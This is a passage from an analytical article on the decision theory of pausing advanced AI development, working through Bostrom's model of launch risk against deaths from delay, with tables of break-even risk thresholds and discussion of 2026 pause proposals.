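| 10 years | impossible | 14.4% | 17.3% | 19.2% |

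The risk must fall by a relative 13% a year to get from 20% to 9.7% in five years, but a fall of just over 9% a year is enough to justify starting to wait. If the risk falls by 10% a year, a planner in the base case gains slightly from waiting eight months, but committing to a five-year wait would cut the average remaining life from 1,120 years to 1,094.

### Months, years or decades

A pause can be better than launching at once and still be far from the best length. The best wait ends when the risk has fallen to the bar, and both very fast and very slow progress shorten it. For each length there is therefore a lowest starting risk from which a planner could want to wait that long:

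(m0 − m1) × T × e^(1 − m0 × T).

For future generations, d replaces m0 in the formula and m1 drops out. The formula assumes steady progress at the most favorable rate. That rate is a little over 60% a year for a one-year wait, 16% to 18% a year for a five-year wait, and 7% to 9% a year for a ten-year wait.

| Best wait of at least | Lowest starting risk, Bostrom's base case | The same, current death rate | Binder's model |
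|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.3% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 year | 6.4% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| 5 years | 29% | 9% | 1.4% |
| 10 years | 51% | 17% | 2.7% |
| 20 years | 80% | 32% | 5.3% |

In the base case, waiting a decade is best only if launching today would more likely than not kill everyone and safety progress is moderate. At today's death rate, a one-in-six risk can be enough to justify waiting that long. A planner who counts future generations may want to wait for decades even if the risk is below 10%.

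If the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is eight months in the base case, roughly ten years at the current death rate, 13 years in Jones's model and 29 in Binder's. If progress instead comes in a burst once the system exists, a planner who counts living people would pause for months or a few years at that point.

Small departures from pure self-interest lengthen the wait considerably. A reader of Bostrom's forum version programmed the basic model and asked how long people would wait if they gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. Every delay in Bostrom's grid grows by at least four years. With a 20% risk and 10% progress, the delay grows from eight months to 11 years, and people lose about 110 years from an average remaining life of 1,120. With Binder's background risk, the same sacrifice raises humanity's chance of a good ending from 81%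 to 93%.

### Who should want an early launch

Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch than healthy, comfortable people. By his formula, at a risk of 20%, a person with a 6% yearly chance of dying (about the level for an 80-year-old in a rich country) gains from waiting only if the risk falls by at least 4.7 points a year. Even a pause that removed all risk would benefit them only if it ended within four years. A healthy 22-year-old in the same country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so they lose nothing by waiting another year, and any safety progress makes the wait worthwhile.

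Prioritarian weighting counts the interests of the worse off more heavily, which moves the threshold toward the 80-year-old's. If the interests of people who would die within the year counted double, the break-even rate at the current death rate would rise from 0.5 points a year to about 1.1.

Giving priority to the worse off can move the best launch date earlier or later, depending on who counts as worse off. Bostrom thinks it is the people with the fewest years left or the shortest total lives, which mostly favors an early launch. He also considers the "full cup" view, on which a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. On that view, the young have the most to lose from a failed launch and the old have little to gain from a successful one, so the best launch date is significantly later. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because of a study of hospital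 patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that life after 70 has value to those living it, but it cannot show that a thousandth year would matter as much as an eighty-first.

### Could the planner put off the launch forever?

A commenter on Bostrom's paper suspected an infinite regress. If the optimal delay in the model is three years today, and next year's population also has an average of 40 years left to live, then the optimal delay next year would seem to be three years again, and the launch would never come.

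The regress does not arise if the risk falls as the model assumes, because the threshold stays fixed while the risk keeps falling toward it.

With realistic ages, the problem still arises but is limited. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, while the death rate among people now alive starts at 0.76% and rises by 0.02 points a year as they age. The best launch date for them is about 16.5 years away. By then, however, the population will include many young people. If its overall death rate is still 0.76%, a planner who counts everyone then living will wait until year 20. The postponement stops there because the risk has fallen to 6.1%, which remains the threshold for each new population.

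Endless delay requires a further failure, such as safety work stalling while the planner keeps expecting it to resume. The launch then slips by a year every year. After ten years, 22% of the original population has died in the base case and safety has not improved. The planner can avoid this by revising the expected rate of progress. A planner who concluded that the rate was below 2.3% a year would launch at once.

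In a footnote, Bostrom describes two other routes to indefinite delay. First, people often discount the immediate future far more steeply than the distant future, like a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be around 50% a minute to explain the swimmer's hesitation. Decision-makers may likewise think "not today" when the launch date arrives, and again on the next date. Second, delay can continue even without inconsistent preferences. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each generation of them may prefer to wait for decades, and their successors will then have the same preference.

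Valuing future life less than present life is unlikely to cause the swimmer's problem by itself. If the risk has stopped falling at 10%, launching today exposes people to a 10% chance of losing the rest of the day, while waiting until tomorrow loses them about 31 days of later life on average. A planner would have to value the future about 300 times less than today to keep waiting. Dread of the launch itself, or fear of blame, could also keep a planner waiting, and the life-years models include neither. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion over the date.

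### When the pause is imperfect

The discussion so far has treated delay as the only downside of a pause. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful developers or into secret military programs. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving, causing a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. A temporary halt might also become a permanent ban.

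These problems enter the break-even rule in two ways. Some reduce the safety gain, for instance because researchers spend the time on paperwork. If only a share s of the promised fall in risk materializes, the promised fall must be 1/s times as large. Others impose a one-off cost, K, measured in points of catastrophe probability. A pause must then promise a fall of

(loss from waiting + K)/s.

The table applies this reasoning to a one-year pause that begins when the risk is 20%. The rival in the fourth row launches at the start of the pause. A permanent ban leaves living people with their ordinary 40 years. In Binder's model, it is as bad as extinction because humanity never achieves its potential.

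| What goes wrong | Fall needed, Bostrom's base case (points) | Fall needed, Binder's model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.95 | 0.08 |
| Only half of the promised safety gain materializes | 3.9 | 0.16 |
| The pause adds one point of risk to the eventual launch | 2.95 | 1.08 |
| A 10% chance that a rival launches instead, at 40% risk | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| A 1% chance that the pause becomes permanent | 2.75 | 0.9 |
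| A 5% chance that the pause becomes permanent | 6.1 | 4.3 |

People who count future generations can be extremely patient about a pause that is certain to end, but they have almost as much to lose from a permanent one as people who count only the living. A 5% chance that the pause becomes permanent narrows the gap between the two groups' thresholds from 24-fold to less than 1.5-fold. If that chance is above roughly a fifth, a pause that starts when the risk is 20% isn't worthwhile on either view, even if it removes all the risk. Anyone who places a high value on centuries of ordinary human life would treat a permanent ban as less of a loss than Binder's model does.

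One-off harms matter most for short pauses. An extra point of risk raises the required decline in risk by half for a one-year pause, but by only a tenth for a five-year pause. But the damage from idle computing power probably grows with the length of the pause. At the pace of hardware growth in Gan's scenario, a two-year pause that did not cover hardware would end with 16 times as much computing power available.

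Bostrom also worries that people who see an early pause achieve nothing will refuse a later one. If the public will accept only one year-long pause, using it before the system exists gives up about seven percentage points of risk reduction, assuming his rates of risk decline and a starting risk of 20%.

A supporter of a pause argued on the forum that most entries in the list describe failed pauses. In the commenter's view, a successful pause would also halt progress in hardware and algorithms, and would end only when there was a consensus on safety or on taking the risk. The commenter added that controlling large data centers is no harder than controlling nuclear material, and that nuclear controls have not produced global totalitarianism. A well-designed pause could avoid many of the harms in the table. But a planner still has to estimate the chance of getting that pause rather than a worse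 one, and in the table a few percent chance of failure can matter more than a year of ordinary deaths. The proposed pause also has no end date, and the danger of indefinite extension is greatest for pauses without one.

### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom distinguishes three ways in which a pause might come about.

In the simplest kind of pause, a developer that is ahead of its competitors uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no enforcement agency and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Its weakness is that it would be short, since he puts current leads at a few months at most. Kokotajlo's survey respondents expected a company to give up about a month. In the base case, a one-month pause that starts at 20% risk breaks even if it lowers the risk by only 0.16 percentage points, and at Bostrom's assumed rate for the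 start of the pause it would lower the risk by 1.9 points. On any of the models, a pause of this kind is therefore much more likely to be too short than too long.

A government moratorium can last longer, but it brings more of the dangers on Bostrom's list, such as bureaucracy, a shift toward military projects and the use of AI to seize power. He thinks a moratorium is less likely to become permanent if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if it grows out of a mass movement against AI. He also thinks it might be better in theory for a government to permit only development that meets safety standards, but that sensible standards would be hard to write precisely. If the AI Futures Project is right that China would need about a year to catch up, the United States could not pause alone for much longer than that without losing its lead.

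An international ban is the only one of the three that could last for decades, so Binder's planner would need one for a long wait. With effective verification, it could avoid the shift toward military projects. But if it covers the whole world, development stops everywhere, and the halt is more likely to become permanent. If some countries stay out, development continues in the least cooperative ones and in secret. Bostrom sees more promise in a limited agreement, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data centers are idle.

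### The lengths people asked for in 2026

Amodei wants to gain one or two years before models reach critical levels of capability. In Bostrom's base case, a one-year delay has to cut a 20% risk to 18% to break even, and a two-year delay has to cut it to 16%. Halving the risk would easily meet either threshold. A 5% risk would have to fall to 2.7% after one year or 0.3% after two, so people who count only those alive today can defend a two-year delay only if they think the current risk is well above 5%, or if they use the current death rate.

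The AI Futures Project's delay to 2040 is much longer. According to Axios, it would depend on a deal among all major world powers, with a verified slowdown in the United States and China. In the base case, a ten-year delay that ended with the 15% risk Kokotajlo expects under the plan would benefit people alive at its start if an immediate launch carried a risk above 33%. That threshold is 21% at the current death rate and 16% in Binder's model.

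Kokotajlo estimates the risk without such a plan at about 70%, far above all three. If that risk were 75%, the plan would still be worthwhile for living people in the base case even with a 50% chance that the ban became permanent. If the risk were 35%, the plan would be worthwhile only if that chance were at most 3%. His case for a decade therefore depends mainly on his estimate of the present danger. It also requires an agreement that Kokotajlo and his coauthors consider politically difficult, though they told Axios it was still good to recommend what would actually be good.

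The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2025 has no end date, although Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. They think an early launch would almost certainly end in doom. If that means a risk above 97%, even Bostrom's simplest model favors never launching over launching now. The best delay then depends on how fast the risk falls. Starting from a risk of 99%, it is 16 years in the base case if the risk falls by 10% a year and 35 years if it falls by 1%. The same model can therefore favor a long ban or an immediate launch, depending on the initial risk and its rate of decline, neither of which anyone has measured.

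Bostrom warns that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and on the forum he advised readers not to focus too much on the exact numbers. A commenter predicted that people would cite the paper for a vague sense that acceleration is desirable, and Bostrom agreed this was plausible. Häggström writes that the thought of policymakers getting hold of the paper gives him nightmares. The limits in the first table are safer to use than the best launch dates because they do not depend on how fast safety improves. They can show that a pause is too long for a given risk and moral view, but a pause within the limit may still fail.

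The calculations also apply to policies that slow AI for other reasons. Bostrom mentions restrictions on chip exports, taxes on data centers and laws that make it harder to lay off workers. At a risk of 20%, a one-month delay caused by one of these policies would break even for living people if it lowered the risk by 0.16 percentage points in the base case, or by 0.04 points at the current death rate. For future generations, a fall of 0.007 points would be enough.
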